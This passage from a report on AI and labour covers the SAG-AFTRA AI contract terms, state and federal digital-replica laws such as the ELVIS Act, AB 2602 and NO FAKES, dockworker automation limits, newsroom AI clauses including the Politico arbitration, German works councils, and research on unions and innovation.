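SAG-AFTRA members approved the last of the contracts, for television animation, on October 29 by 94.5 percent to 5.05 percent (Ray 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). It adopts the AI improvements from the live-action contracts and keeps provisions written for animation (Lang 2026, *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*). Voice actors need their own provisions because the live-action definition of a synthetic does not fit cartoon characters, which viewers don't mistake for human performers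 even if AI generates their voices.

### Loopholes closed, or a ban forgone

Some actors regard anything short of an outright ban on synthetics as a failure by their union, according to FeedBagel's *SAG-AFTRA's AI Deal Closes Key Loopholes in Hollywood Actor Protections*. They have grounds for complaint, because a studio may still use a synthetic in a human role, and the promise not to do so without good reason depends on a phrase that nobody has defined. The studios denied that they planned to use synthetics, but if that were true, a ban would not have affected them. Their unwillingness to accept one suggests that they want to keep the option.

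The directors have a promise that a person will do their work, so TheWrap goes too far in considering a ban impossible for any union to negotiate now that studios are experimenting with the technology. But a film has one director and may have a hundred speaking parts, so that promise costs a studio much less than the same promise to actors would. A ban would probably have required a strike, less than three years after the last one, by members who were short of work and worried about their health insurance.

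The union's defenders can point out that the value test may come close to a ban in practice. If a replica can do whatever a synthetic can, and saving money doesn't count as value, a signatory studio will seldom have an acceptable reason to use a synthetic in a human role. But if arbitrators accept cost as a reason, the rule will add little more than a month's delay and a negotiable fee. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, expects the two sides to work out the details on real projects and thinks the results could lead to firmer terms in the next contract.

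## From union contracts to laws on digital replicas

A company that has not signed a guild's contract can copy an actor's voice without breaking any of the terms won in 2023 and 2026. The guilds have tried to close gaps like this by persuading legislators to turn some of what they bargained for into law, starting with residuals.

### Residuals follow the film

Film rights often change hands. A small company may make one film under the guilds' contracts, sell it to a buyer that never promised the guilds anything, and shut down. The contracts require the seller to have the buyer sign an assumption agreement, which makes the buyer responsible for paying residuals, but a company about to close loses little by skipping this step.

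The DGA pushed for a federal law to deal with the problem, as Bedrossian recounts, and Congress passed it in October 1998. Under the U.S. Code's *Assumption of contractual obligations related to transfers of rights in motion pictures*, a buyer that knew or had reason to know that a union contract covered the film owes residuals as if it had signed the contract. A guild can put buyers on notice by listing the film on its public website. Even a buyer that had no reason to know must pay if a court confirms an arbitration award against the seller and the seller cannot pay within 90 days. That buyer can then sue the seller for its losses.

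If the new owner licenses such a film to free television for $300,000, it owes the credited writers 1.2 percent, or $3,600, even if the original producer no longer exists. The television station owes nothing, because the law exempts companies that acquire only the right to show a film. It also exempts lenders that take a film as collateral and anyone who buys the film from them after a default. The exemption for lenders and their buyers could matter a good deal for independent films, whose producers often borrow against the rights. Besides relying on the law, the DGA vets companies before production and may require a parent company's guarantee or a cash reserve for residuals.

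The 1998 law enforces the guilds' contracts without adding to them. People who work on a nonunion film get nothing from the law, and a buyer owes only what the contract's formula yields, even if that formula is poor. The law also covers only residuals and related notices, so a buyer outside the contracts does not take on the duty to get an actor's consent before reusing a digital replica. Most of the replica laws go further by protecting people whether or not they belong to a union.

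### Tennessee, California and New York

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, short for Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security, took effect in July 2024. It added the voice, including a simulated one, to an older state law that protected a person's name and likeness. Anyone who publishes a person's voice or likeness knowing that the person has not authorized it can be liable, and so can anyone who distributes software whose main purpose is to make unauthorized copies. The person whose voice or likeness was used can sue, as can a record company on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. The recording industry led the campaign for the law, with SAG-AFTRA's support.

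SAG-AFTRA played a larger part in California, where it sponsored two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed at its headquarters in September 2024. Both have been in force since January 2025. AB 2602 limits the rights to a digital replica that a living person can sign away in a contract. AB 1836 covers performers for 70 years after their death. A company that uses a replica of a dead performer in a film, series or recording without the rights holder's consent owes the rights holder at least $10,000, with exceptions for uses such as news, satire and documentary.

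New York has a contract law much like AB 2602, also backed by SAG-AFTRA and in force since January 2025. The union also supported a New York law on synthetic performers in advertising, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025 and in effect since June 2026. Advertisers that know a commercial contains a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose this. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, and performers cannot sue under the law.

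The New York disclosure law is the only one of these that covers a character like Tilly Norwood, because the others protect recognizable people. It exempts commercials for films and shows in which the synthetic performer appears. It also does not stop an advertiser from using a synthetic performer or require payment for one, as SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contract does.

### California's law and the union's clause

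AB 2602 deals with the same problem as the consent rules in SAG-AFTRA's film and television contract.

| | AB 2602 | SAG-AFTRA's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone who signs a contract for personal or professional services | Performers working for signatories |
| Consent | A vague replica clause is unenforceable if neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person | Consent to a reasonably specific use, and new consent for each project |
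| Payment | No minimum | Pay for the days the performer would have worked, or at least a day's minimum for an independently created replica |
| Enforcement | The person must go to court, and the law sets no damages | The union can file a grievance and go to arbitration |

Suppose a narrator with no lawyer or union records an audiobook and signs a contract that lets the publisher use her voice "for any purpose." The publisher then clones her voice and releases ten more books. AB 2602 removes the publisher's permission to do this, because the replica did work she would otherwise have done in person and the contract did not describe that use. The law does not itself entitle her to money, so she would need another legal claim, such as one under the state's older law on the commercial use of a person's voice.

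The publisher can easily avoid the problem next time by writing "to narrate ten further books in this series." If the narrator needs the job and signs, the contract satisfies the law even if she gets no extra pay. AB 2602 gives nonunion workers a better chance of knowing what they are selling, but it doesn't set a price, as the union contract does.

Under California's law, representation by a union also counts in place of a lawyer if the union's contract expressly covers replicas. A producer working under such a contract therefore doesn't have to worry that a court will throw out its replica clauses, which gives producers a small reason to sign one.

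### A federal right in voice and likeness

The NO FAKES Act would create a national version of these rights. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* traces the bill from a discussion draft in 2023, the year of the actors' strike, through versions in 2024 and 2025 to the one introduced on May 20, 2026. SAG-AFTRA has campaigned for it, and its members' open letter to Congress drew 16,000 signatures, according to *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures* (Fuster, 2026). The bill's supporters also include the recording industry and major technology firms, S&P Global (2026) reported.

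Democrat Chris Coons and Republican Marsha Blackburn, the lead sponsors of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), drafted it as a substitute for the original bill. The revised text would give everyone a property right in digital replicas of their voice and appearance. People could not sell this right while alive, but they could license it for up to ten years at a time, in writing and with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A finished film could stay in circulation after the license ended. A minor's license would need a court's approval, last no more than five years and end at 18.

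These licensing rules would not apply to a license governed by a union contract that addresses replicas. Unions could therefore bargain for terms that suit their industry, and the consent rules SAG-AFTRA has already won are in some ways stricter than the bill. But the exemption also covers the rules for minors, so a child working under such a contract could lose the automatic expiry and court review unless the contract provided similar protections.

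The person depicted, or whoever holds the rights after death, could sue anyone who knowingly made an unauthorized replica public. Record companies could sue over replicas of their exclusive artists. Unions would have no such right, so an actor who now relies on SAG-AFTRA to bring a grievance would have to sue in federal court. A studio that lost would owe $25,000 for each work, or the actor's losses plus the studio's profits from the replica, whichever was greater. The $25,000 equals about 21 days' pay at the 2023 minimum for actors, and the studio would normally also pay the actor's legal fees, so even a little-known performer might find a lawyer willing to take the case.

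The contract requires notice and consent before a studio scans a performer, whereas liability under the bill begins only when the replica reaches the public. The bill also sets no minimum fee for a license and would not apply to licenses signed before it became law.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 18. On September 30 Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, although he had voted for the bill in the Judiciary Committee. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Coons called the bill the most "ready-to-go AI-related bill there is." The Senate can still hold an ordinary vote, but the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

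### Satire and takedowns

Cruz objected mainly on free-speech grounds. He questioned whether the bill could cover AI-generated images like those President Donald Trump shares on social media, or satire from sites like The Onion. According to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*, Republicans Mike Lee and Eric Schmitt had raised First Amendment concerns in committee, and Democrat Alex Padilla had noted the obligations the bill places on online platforms.

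Blackburn replied that the bill would not threaten free speech and was a tool against online scams. The bill's text supports her on the specific examples. It excludes satire, parody, commentary, news and many documentary uses, so a satirist who was sued would have a good defense. The exclusions do not apply to sexually explicit material.

The takedown process is harder to defend. When a platform receives a valid complaint, it must remove the material as soon as feasible to avoid liability, and some platforms must also block identical copies uploaded later. A person who thinks the removal was a mistake must send a notarized statement under penalty of perjury and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform may then restore the material, but only after at least 14 days, so a parody of a candidate could easily stay offline until after the election.

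Anyone who knowingly files a false complaint would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider in good faith whether the material was parody would count as knowing. This should discourage careless complaints from studios and record companies, but a platform would still risk little by removing lawful material and much more by leaving up unlawful material. A platform that made no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work.

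However, the bill imposes no general duty to monitor uploads, and a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a replica would owe only actual damages. Large technology firms support the bill, which suggests that they find its duties acceptable. Compliance may cost more for small services that lack software for matching copies.

### Federal limits on state laws

Broader efforts to stop states from regulating AI also threaten state replica laws. In 2025 a proposal to block state AI rules for five years collapsed after Blackburn, whose state had passed the ELVIS Act, withdrew from a compromise with Cruz. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC argues that no president or agency can erase such laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). An executive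 order cannot override a state statute by itself, so the greater risk is an act of Congress.

In June 2026 a bipartisan House draft proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The White House meanwhile offered to support NO FAKES and children's online safety legislation if Congress blocked state AI laws (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*, 2026). Performers could have gained a federal right in their likenesses but lost state protections, such as New York's disclosure rule, depending on how Congress defined an AI law. That summer Cruz told Trump that the package had no realistic path through the Senate.

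NO FAKES would override state claims over digital replicas in films, recordings and other expressive works, except for claims that existed on January 2, 2025. California's and New York's contract laws took effect the day before, so they would survive, as would Tennessee's older law. New York's disclosure law probably would too, because it covers synthetic performers, which don't copy real people and so are not replicas.

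A single national rule has advantages for performers, whose replicas can spread across the country in minutes. But it would stop states from fixing new gaps in the protections covering expressive works, and states have acted much faster. The five state laws described here all passed between March 2024 and December 2025, while versions of NO FAKES have been circulating since 2023.

### Training on old performances and scripts

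Neither the contracts nor these laws settle whether a company needs permission or must pay to train AI on past performances and scripts. The 2026 contracts require companies to tell the guilds about some licenses for training but leave any payment open to discussion.

The only AI tools NO FAKES would regulate are those designed primarily to copy specific people, those with little other commercial use, and those marketed for that purpose. A general video generator trained on thousands of films would fit none of these descriptions, and its maker would not be liable merely because a customer used it to make a replica. An actor could act against a recognizable copy of herself, but could do nothing under the bill if her performances had only helped the system learn how people cry or walk across a room.

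Writers would get even less protection, since a script contains neither a voice nor a face. Copyright often wouldn't help them, because the studio usually owns the copyright in a script it commissioned.

Creative workers do not all want the same remedy. Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 artists, designers, writers and programmers about AI training and found that the slogan "consent, credit and compensation" was harder to apply than it sounds. Their paper also cites studies in which creative workers gave up some pay in return for credit, which American copyright law does not guarantee. The WGA can decide who wrote a film, but nobody has a workable way to credit thousands of writers for what a model learned from their scripts. Payment is easier to imagine. A company could put a percentage of each training license into a fund, much as record companies have done for musicians since the 1940s.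 The guilds would then have to choose between paying the people whose work trained the system and paying those who lose jobs to it.

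## AI bargaining outside entertainment

Most people whose work AI may change have no guild contract. Replica laws do little for them, because an employer can automate a call center without copying anyone's face or voice. A few groups outside entertainment have won some control over their employers' technology. East Coast dockworkers have kept fully automated equipment out of their ports, and some journalists can make a publisher bargain before it introduces an AI tool. German law gives elected employee representatives a veto over software that can monitor staff.

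### Machines on the docks

Until 1960, West Coast dockworkers protected jobs by keeping the work slow. Their rules fixed the size of work gangs, limited how much cargo a sling could lift and sometimes made men restack goods that a truck driver had already stacked. In October 1960 their union, now called the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU), gave up most of these rules in the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement. Employers could then bring in machines almost freely, and in return they paid about $29 million over five and a half years. The money funded a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week for fully registered men if machinery took their work, and a payment of $7,920 to each man who retired at 65 after 25 years on the docks.

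Cargo grew so quickly in the 1960s that the men never drew on the guarantee, and in 1966 they divided the unused money, about $13 million. The guarantee did not cover newer men who lacked full registration. Containers then eliminated far more work than either side had expected. The union struck for more than four months in 1971 and 1972 and won a new weekly pay guarantee, but it had already conceded the employers' right to choose their equipment.

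In 2008 the International Longshore and Warehouse Union accepted automated terminals. At one in Long Beach, autonomous trucks and cranes have replaced all human operators, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The union's 2023 contract set the number of mechanics at automated terminals, but S&P Global reported that the union had little success offsetting its earlier concessions.

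The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), a separate union on the East and Gulf coasts, also began by accepting payments. In November 1960 a New York arbitration board awarded it $1 a ton on container cargo that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier, with lower rates on ships that carried fewer containers. The *Master Contract*, the ILA's current agreement with the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), an employers' group, reprints the award.

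The first royalty is still $1 a ton, and inflation has cut its value by about nine tenths. The union made up some of the loss by winning a second $1 royalty in 1971, a third in 1977 and later a fourth, which is now $1.50. A container that outsiders packed with 15 tons of cargo therefore brings in $67.50, of which $30 goes to dockworkers in cash and $37.50 to their health plan. Like the musicians' record royalty, the payment has lasted, but the union has had to bargain repeatedly to keep it worth much.

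### The East Coast limits on automation

The ILA's contract also bars remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes and fully automated terminals and container equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction." It runs until September 2030 and covers 24,000 container workers at 14 ports, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, port employers sign historic 6-year contract*. S&P Global (2023) reported that the previous contract also prohibited full automation.

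The definition is narrow, since an employer might satisfy it with one supervisor watching a yard full of machines. More specific rules partly address this for the rail-mounted or rubber-tired cranes that stack containers in the yard. An ILA operator may work remotely but must control both vertical and horizontal movement. Each crane needs its own operator whenever the terminal is serving trucks and ships at once. Cranes already in use when the parties signed are exempt.

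An employer that wants other new equipment must notify the union before buying it and propose how many people will run it. Local negotiators then have 120 days to agree, and a joint committee has another 30. Any remaining dispute must go to arbitration within 30 more days, and the arbitrator must rule within 30 days of the end of the proceedings. The union can therefore delay new equipment for about seven months, plus the time the hearings take. It cannot veto equipment that the contract does not ban, because the arbitrator's decision is final.

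The guilds' AI clauses have no remedies as strong as those in the dockworkers' contract. An employer that breaks the dockworkers' rules owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is more than the straight-time wages of 30 dockworkers at the current top rate of $54 an hour. If the employer refuses to acknowledge a violation, the union may stop work, although the contract otherwise forbids strikes.

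After a three-day strike that began on October 1, 2024, the ILA sought language that would have stopped ports from adding semi-automated equipment like that already used in Virginia and at Bayonne, New Jersey, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024). Employers replied that they could handle more cargo only by packing terminals more densely, because hardly anyone was building new ones. *Zero automation tolerance* (Angell, 2024) reported that talks broke down in November over semi-automation. President-elect Donald Trump publicly backed the union in December, and on February 25, 2025, members ratified the contract, with a 62 percent raise over six years, according to Progressive Railroading's *Longshoremen ratify 6-year contract with USMX* (2025).

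Employers could still use semi-automated cranes, but with guaranteed operators. Neither side got all it wanted, but the employers could grow and the union kept jobs on each new machine. Unions on the two coasts face much the same technology and have similar power to stop trade. Their contracts differ mainly because the western union sold its control over machinery decades ago and has not been able to regain it.

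### AI clauses in newsrooms

Journalists have less leverage than dockworkers, who can close ports, and most bargain with one publisher at a time. The NewsGuild, which represents more journalists than any other American union, had AI language in 57 of its 283 contracts at US news organizations in early 2026, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. The first such contracts date from 2023.

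The AI clauses vary widely. NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* quotes the terms at *The New Republic* and the publisher Ziff Davis. NewsGuild of New York's *NewsGuild of NY–represented journalists at TIME win new contract* (2026) and MediaPost's *'New York Magazine' Signs Contract Deal, Prevents A Walkout* summarize those at *TIME* and *New York Magazine*.

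| Employer | Limits on use | Protection for jobs |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Republic* | Staff may use generative AI as an aid, but not as the primary tool for creating editorial work | No layoffs or pay cuts because of AI, and no filling vacancies with it |
| *Time* | Tools must meet editorial standards, and the company must give 14 days' notice of new ones | No layoffs due to AI |
| *New York* magazine | Full transparency about editorial use | No layoffs due solely to AI, and four extra weeks' severance where AI is part of the reason |
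| Ziff Davis | People with editing responsibilities must direct and review AI content, and the company must label it | No layoffs or cuts in base pay because of generative AI |

The word "solely" weakens the *New York* clause, since few layoffs have only one cause and the company knows its reasons better than the union does. The *Time* clause has no such qualifier, but a newsroom can shrink by not replacing people who leave. Of these four contracts, only *The New Republic*'s addresses this. According to Nieman Lab, the Ziff Davis terms protect jobs but don't restrict particular uses of AI, such as drafting a whole article.

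Employers often refuse such terms because a contract lasts for years and the technology changes in months. Tyson Evans, an executive at the investigative newsroom ProPublica, made that argument in CJR's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). ProPublica's staff struck for a day in April 2026, partly over AI. NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition* reports that they won a four-year contract, which creates a joint committee and requires the company to maintain an AI policy with a commitment to transparency and human involvement. The union's list of gains does not include a ban on AI layoffs. Evans had offered larger severance payments instead.

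His argument is reasonable for a rule about a particular tool but weaker for general principles that a company already accepts. The *New York Times*'s own editorial principles require human guidance and review of generative AI, but the company has resisted putting that requirement in the contract. Unless the contract includes it, management can change the rule whenever it likes and the union cannot take a breach to arbitration. The *Times* union also wants a share of the money from licensing its members' work. A union member says in NewsGuild's account of the talks that management struck that proposal but kept language letting the company sell the work for AI training.

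### The Politico arbitration

Politico's journalists won a contract in 2024 after 20 months of negotiations, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO and E&E News staffers ink first contract*. It requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that would materially affect job duties or could lead to layoffs. Any AI used in newsgathering must also meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

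That August, Politico published AI-written live summaries of the Democratic National Convention without notifying the union, and did so again during the vice-presidential debate. In March 2025 it gave subscribers Report-Builder, a tool that produced policy reports from its journalism. According to NewsGuild's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO’s AI Violations* (2025), one summary used the phrase "criminal migrants," which the newsroom's style guide forbids. The tool's reports described *Roe v. Wade* as still the law and invented lobbying causes for groups that did not exist.

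The arbitrator ruled for the union on November 26, 2025. NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) reports his findings that Politico had given neither notice nor a chance to bargain over either product, and that no editor had reviewed the output. He wrote that AI, as Politico had used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output." Most details of the ruling come from the union, but Politico's managers did not dispute it. *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) prints a statement in which they said they respected the decision and that the company did not plan on "being left behind."

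The two sides then spent months negotiating a remedy. In May 2026 Politico agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive the live summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. This went further than the clause required, since the contract gave the union no veto and Politico could have tried to negotiate a version of Report-Builder with editors checking each report. Politico presumably decided that the product was not worth that expense.

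The clause was easier to enforce than the Hollywood guilds' clauses because the AI output was public and the journalists could see the mistakes themselves. Even so, the remedy came 21 months after the union's first grievance, by which time Report-Builder had been available for more than a year. The ruling binds only Politico, though other arbitrators may find it persuasive. Its criticism of AI's accuracy will matter less as models improve, but the duty to give notice applies however good the tool is.

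### One company, several contracts

The newspaper chain McClatchy employs reporters both with and without such clauses. It uses an AI tool built on Anthropic's Claude to repackage their stories for particular audiences. CJR found that the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which has no union, names the reporter on these versions and adds that AI assisted. Reporters at the *Sacramento Bee*, whose contract has included AI terms since February 2026, keep their names off the AI versions, and the paper credits an editor or the staff instead.

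McClatchy has said it will put reporters' names on AI-generated versions unless a contract forbids it. The Sacramento contract therefore controls whose name appears on an AI version, which matters to a reporter's reputation, but it has not kept the tool out of the paper. Unions at several McClatchy papers have filed grievances claiming that the company broke older clauses on advance notice of major technological changes. Another CJR article reported that the company eliminated its national news team in November 2025.

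Unions elsewhere have also disputed which jobs AI rules should cover. By September 2026 the *Seattle Times* had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories, but its union picketed that month because copy editors and photographers had no similar protection (Kaste 2026, *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*). In November, Reuters journalists authorized a strike that would have been their first open-ended stoppage since 1980 (Culpepper 2026, *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*). They reached a tentative deal in December with a 12 percent raise and AI rules (Lindsay 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract Touting 12% Wage Lift*).

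### German works councils

German law lets employees have a say over workplace technology without first winning it in a contract. Under the Works Constitution Act, employees in any private workplace with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council, which is legally separate from the unions. The employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use "technical devices designed to monitor the behavior or performance of the employees." Since 1975 the Federal Labor Court has interpreted "designed" to cover any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. Most workplace software records who did what, so the rule covers far more than cameras and time clocks.

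If the two sides cannot agree, either may go to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, often a labor judge. Its decision is binding. A works council may not strike, so the committee takes the place of a strike. Under AI rules the legislature added in 2021, an employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI, discuss those plans with it, and pay for an outside expert when the council has to assess an AI system.

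If a German insurer wants to give its claims staff an AI assistant that logs every question they ask, its works council can refuse until the insurer agrees, for example, to delete the logs after a month and never use them in performance reviews. If the insurer switches the assistant on anyway, the council can ask a labor court to stop it.

The works council's veto depends on monitoring, so it may not apply when the employer collects no data. In January 2024 a Hamburg labor court rejected a council's attempt to stop a company from letting employees use ChatGPT. The employees used private accounts in a web browser, so the employer could not see what they typed. The court also treated the company's guidelines on AI as instructions about how to do the work, which an employer may issue alone. The veto could apply to a company that buys business accounts with usage records.

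Works councils have much less power over job losses. When a company with more than 20 employees plans a major change, such as fundamentally new working methods or mass layoffs, it must try to agree with the council on whether and how to go ahead. The council cannot block the change, but in most such cases the conciliation committee can impose a compensation plan with severance pay. In American effects bargaining, by contrast, no agency can dictate the payment. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces have a council, but larger workplaces are more likely to have one, so councils cover roughly two fifths of private-sector employees.

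Other European laws give workers information rather than a veto. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a 2021 Spanish law that entitles worker representatives to know the rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. An EU directive requires human oversight and consultation on digital labor platforms, such as delivery apps. In 2025 Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reported a survey in which 20 percent of service-sector unions had an agreement addressing AI and another 42 percent were in talks. A union with an agreement at only one employer could be counted in the 20 percent, so the share of workers with AI terms may be much smaller.

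### Severance, safeguards and robots

Las Vegas hotel workers have mostly bargained for compensation for jobs lost to technology. In 2023 the Culinary Workers Union settled with the three largest casino companies on the Strip just before a strike deadline. A worker whose job disappears because of technology or AI gets $2,000 for each year of service and can seek another job in the company. A bartender with 15 years would receive $30,000. The payment gives the employer some reason to retrain people, but it is a one-time cost that the employer could recover within a year by replacing a full-time bartender with a machine.

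Nurses have started to win rules on how AI is used. In February 2026, more than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian reached a tentative deal that ended a strike and included raises of over 12 percent and, for the first time, safeguards on AI, their union told Fortune (2026). Hospitals also have their own reason to keep people in charge, because they are liable for mistakes in treatment.

In January 2026, after Hyundai announced plans to use humanoid robots at its plant in Georgia from 2028, the company's South Korean union declared that no such robot would enter its members' workplaces without an agreement. The union has often struck in Korea, so it can probably make ignoring this demand expensive for Hyundai there. But it has no members in Georgia, so Hyundai can first develop the robots there and show that they work.

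### Workers without a union

About a third of American public employees belonged to a union in 2025, but just under 6 percent of private-sector workers did, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In finance and in professional and technical services, the rate is below 2 percent. These industries employ many of the people whose tasks current AI can do, including programmers, financial analysts, paralegals and bookkeepers. Customer-service agents are also highly exposed to AI, and few outside telecommunications and the airlines are unionized. Even among journalists, only about one in six belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited by CJR, while a further 41 percent said they would join if they could.

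Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, reviews research on customer-support agents and freelancers. An AI assistant helped 5,172 customer-support agents resolve 15 percent more issues an hour on average. Without a union, the employer alone decides whether to respond with higher pay or fewer agents. Freelancers, who have no legal right to bargain collectively, lost jobs and income where text and image generators could do similar work.

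Organizing workers such as call-center staff and bookkeepers now would not quickly give them the guilds' leverage. Because the guilds bargain across the industry, a studio that accepts an AI rule knows its main competitors must follow it. If a single call-center company agreed to limit its use of AI, it could lose its clients to one that had not. Screenwriters also benefit from copyright law, and actors can draw public attention that bookkeepers cannot.

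A union's ability to stop the business matters at least as much as its members' copyright or fame. Dockworkers have neither, yet their limits on automation are stricter than the actors' limits on synthetic performers. They share one contract across a whole coast, and employers cannot easily send ships elsewhere or replace the people who unload them. Customer-service agents have less leverage because the software they want to restrict could answer many of the calls during a strike.

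### Bills on AI at work

Unions have asked legislators to give nonunion workers some of the same protections, with limited success. The best known attempt is California's "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, sponsored by the state's labor federation. It would have required employers to notify workers before using automated systems to make employment decisions, and barred them from relying solely on software to discipline or fire anyone. The legislature passed it in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that the notice rules were so broad that they would cover innocuous tools. In 2023 and 2024, he had vetoed two Teamsters-backed bills that would have required a human safety operator in heavy driverless trucks.

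The replica bills that Newsom signed in 2024 put little new burden on the studios, since SAG-AFTRA's contract already required consent. SB 7 would have placed new duties on employers in every industry, and business groups campaigned against it.

The AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, supported the No Robot Bosses Act of 2023, which would have restricted automated decisions about hiring, discipline and firing. The bill lapsed in Congress without a vote.

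Narrower bills have done better. In 2025 Oregon, with the support of its nurses' union, barred AI systems from using the title of nurse. A New York law enacted in December 2024 requires state agencies to review their automated decision systems and protects state employees from losing their positions to the systems. Those employees are already far more likely to belong to unions than programmers or bank staff.

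## What studies of unions and new technology have found

The guild strikes, port agreements and newsroom contracts show what unions won, but not what companies would have done without a union. Economists have tried to find out by comparing many workplaces with and without a union, an elected council or worker seats on the company's board. Most of this research covers patents, robots and other equipment. Studies of AI have only begun to appear.

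### Two theories

The argument that unions discourage investment rests on the hold-up problem, which Paul Grout set out formally in 1984. A company can walk away before it buys a machine, but once it has bought one that it can't easily resell, the union can demand a share of what the machine earns.

Suppose a company can spend $10 million on equipment that will bring in $12 million. After it buys the equipment, the union's contract expires and the union demands a quarter of the $12 million. A strike would leave the equipment idle, so the company pays the $3 million and loses $1 million overall. A company that expects this won't buy the equipment, and the union will get nothing. The company would go ahead only if it expected the union to take less than $2 million, or a sixth of the receipts.

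If the union agreed in advance to take a quarter of the $2 million profit, both sides would gain, with $500,000 going to the union and $1.5 million to the company. But equipment can last 15 years and a contract only three or four, so the union can't easily promise not to ask for more later. Workers also have good reason to distrust a share of profits, as Hollywood's accounting disputes show. Residuals largely avoid the problem of later demands because a studio knows the rate before it makes a film, and 1.2 percent of $12 million is only $144,000.

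Some unions want to discourage investment in new technology. In *Globalisation and union opposition to technological change*, Lommerud, Meland and Straume (2005) modeled two competing firms in different countries and found that opposition is rational when the union cares much more about jobs than wages and when cheaper labor would not lead the company to hire many more people. In the model, freer trade usually strengthens the union's opposition.

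The rival theory emphasizes workers' voice in decisions. Workers know things about their jobs that managers don't, and they are more likely to share that knowledge and learn new skills if they trust that they won't lose their jobs as a result. Richard Freeman and Edward Lazear argued in 1995 that works councils like Germany's could build this trust.

A council can also make a company take account of losses it would otherwise ignore. If a robot would save a company $500,000 but cost the workers it replaced $1 million in earnings, a company that counts only its own profit will buy it. If the council can make the company spend $600,000 on keeping and retraining those workers, it won't. It would still buy a robot that saved $3 million. On this theory, companies with a council may make fewer but better investments.

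### Close union votes in the United States

A simple comparison of union and nonunion firms is misleading, because unions tend to organize particular kinds of firms. DiNardo and Lee (2004) dealt with this problem by comparing workplaces where the union narrowly won an election with workplaces where it narrowly lost, since the two groups are probably much alike otherwise.

*Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (Bradley, Kim and Tian, 2017) applied this method to patents. Three years after a vote, firms where the union had narrowly won had 8.7 percent fewer patents than firms where it had narrowly lost, and the quality of their patents was 12.5 percent lower. Unionized firms spent less on research, their inventors produced less, and some of the most innovative inventors left. Firms also moved research away from states where unions won elections.

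The results fit the hold-up theory, but they could also reflect how hard American employers try to avoid unions. Wang and Young (2022) studied around 27,000 elections held between 1981 and 2005, including many that were not close. Unionization reduced a workplace's employment and its chances of survival, especially in manufacturing. The losses were greatest where the company had strongly opposed the union and could shift production elsewhere. If a company moves its laboratory to another state, innovation falls at the original site but not necessarily overall.

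Results from close votes may also not apply to unions that win easily. Lee and Mas, in *Long-Run Impacts of Unions on Firms*, found that new unions reduced companies' stock market value between 1961 and 1999 by at least $40,500 per unionized worker on average. When they compared only narrow wins with narrow losses, the effect was close to zero. Unions with strong support probably cost shareholders more, and they may affect research differently.

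Patents also measure invention rather than use. A newspaper can rent a chatbot, or a port can buy a crane, without inventing anything. The patent result is therefore weak evidence of whether unions stop employers from adopting other companies' technology.

The effect on patents may also be particular to the United States. *Do unions affect innovation in Italy?* (INAPP, 2018) found that unionized Italian firms were more likely to file patents than nonunion competitors. This is only a correlation, and successful firms may be more likely to have unions, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that unions reduce innovation everywhere.

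### German robots

Germany offers better evidence on adoption because it has many industrial robots and many workplaces with works councils. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) compared local labor markets by how many robots their industries were likely to install. Robots eliminated manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs fully made up for them. Existing factory workers tended to keep their jobs and take on new tasks, while young people entering the labor force bore most of the losses. The job losses were concentrated in regions where few workers belonged to unions.

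*Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) matched each production worker at plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with a worker at a plant that had no robots. The two workers in each pair had similar pay and experience and worked in the same industry, and either both of their plants had a works council or neither did. The sample covered about 17,700 workers in 718 plants.

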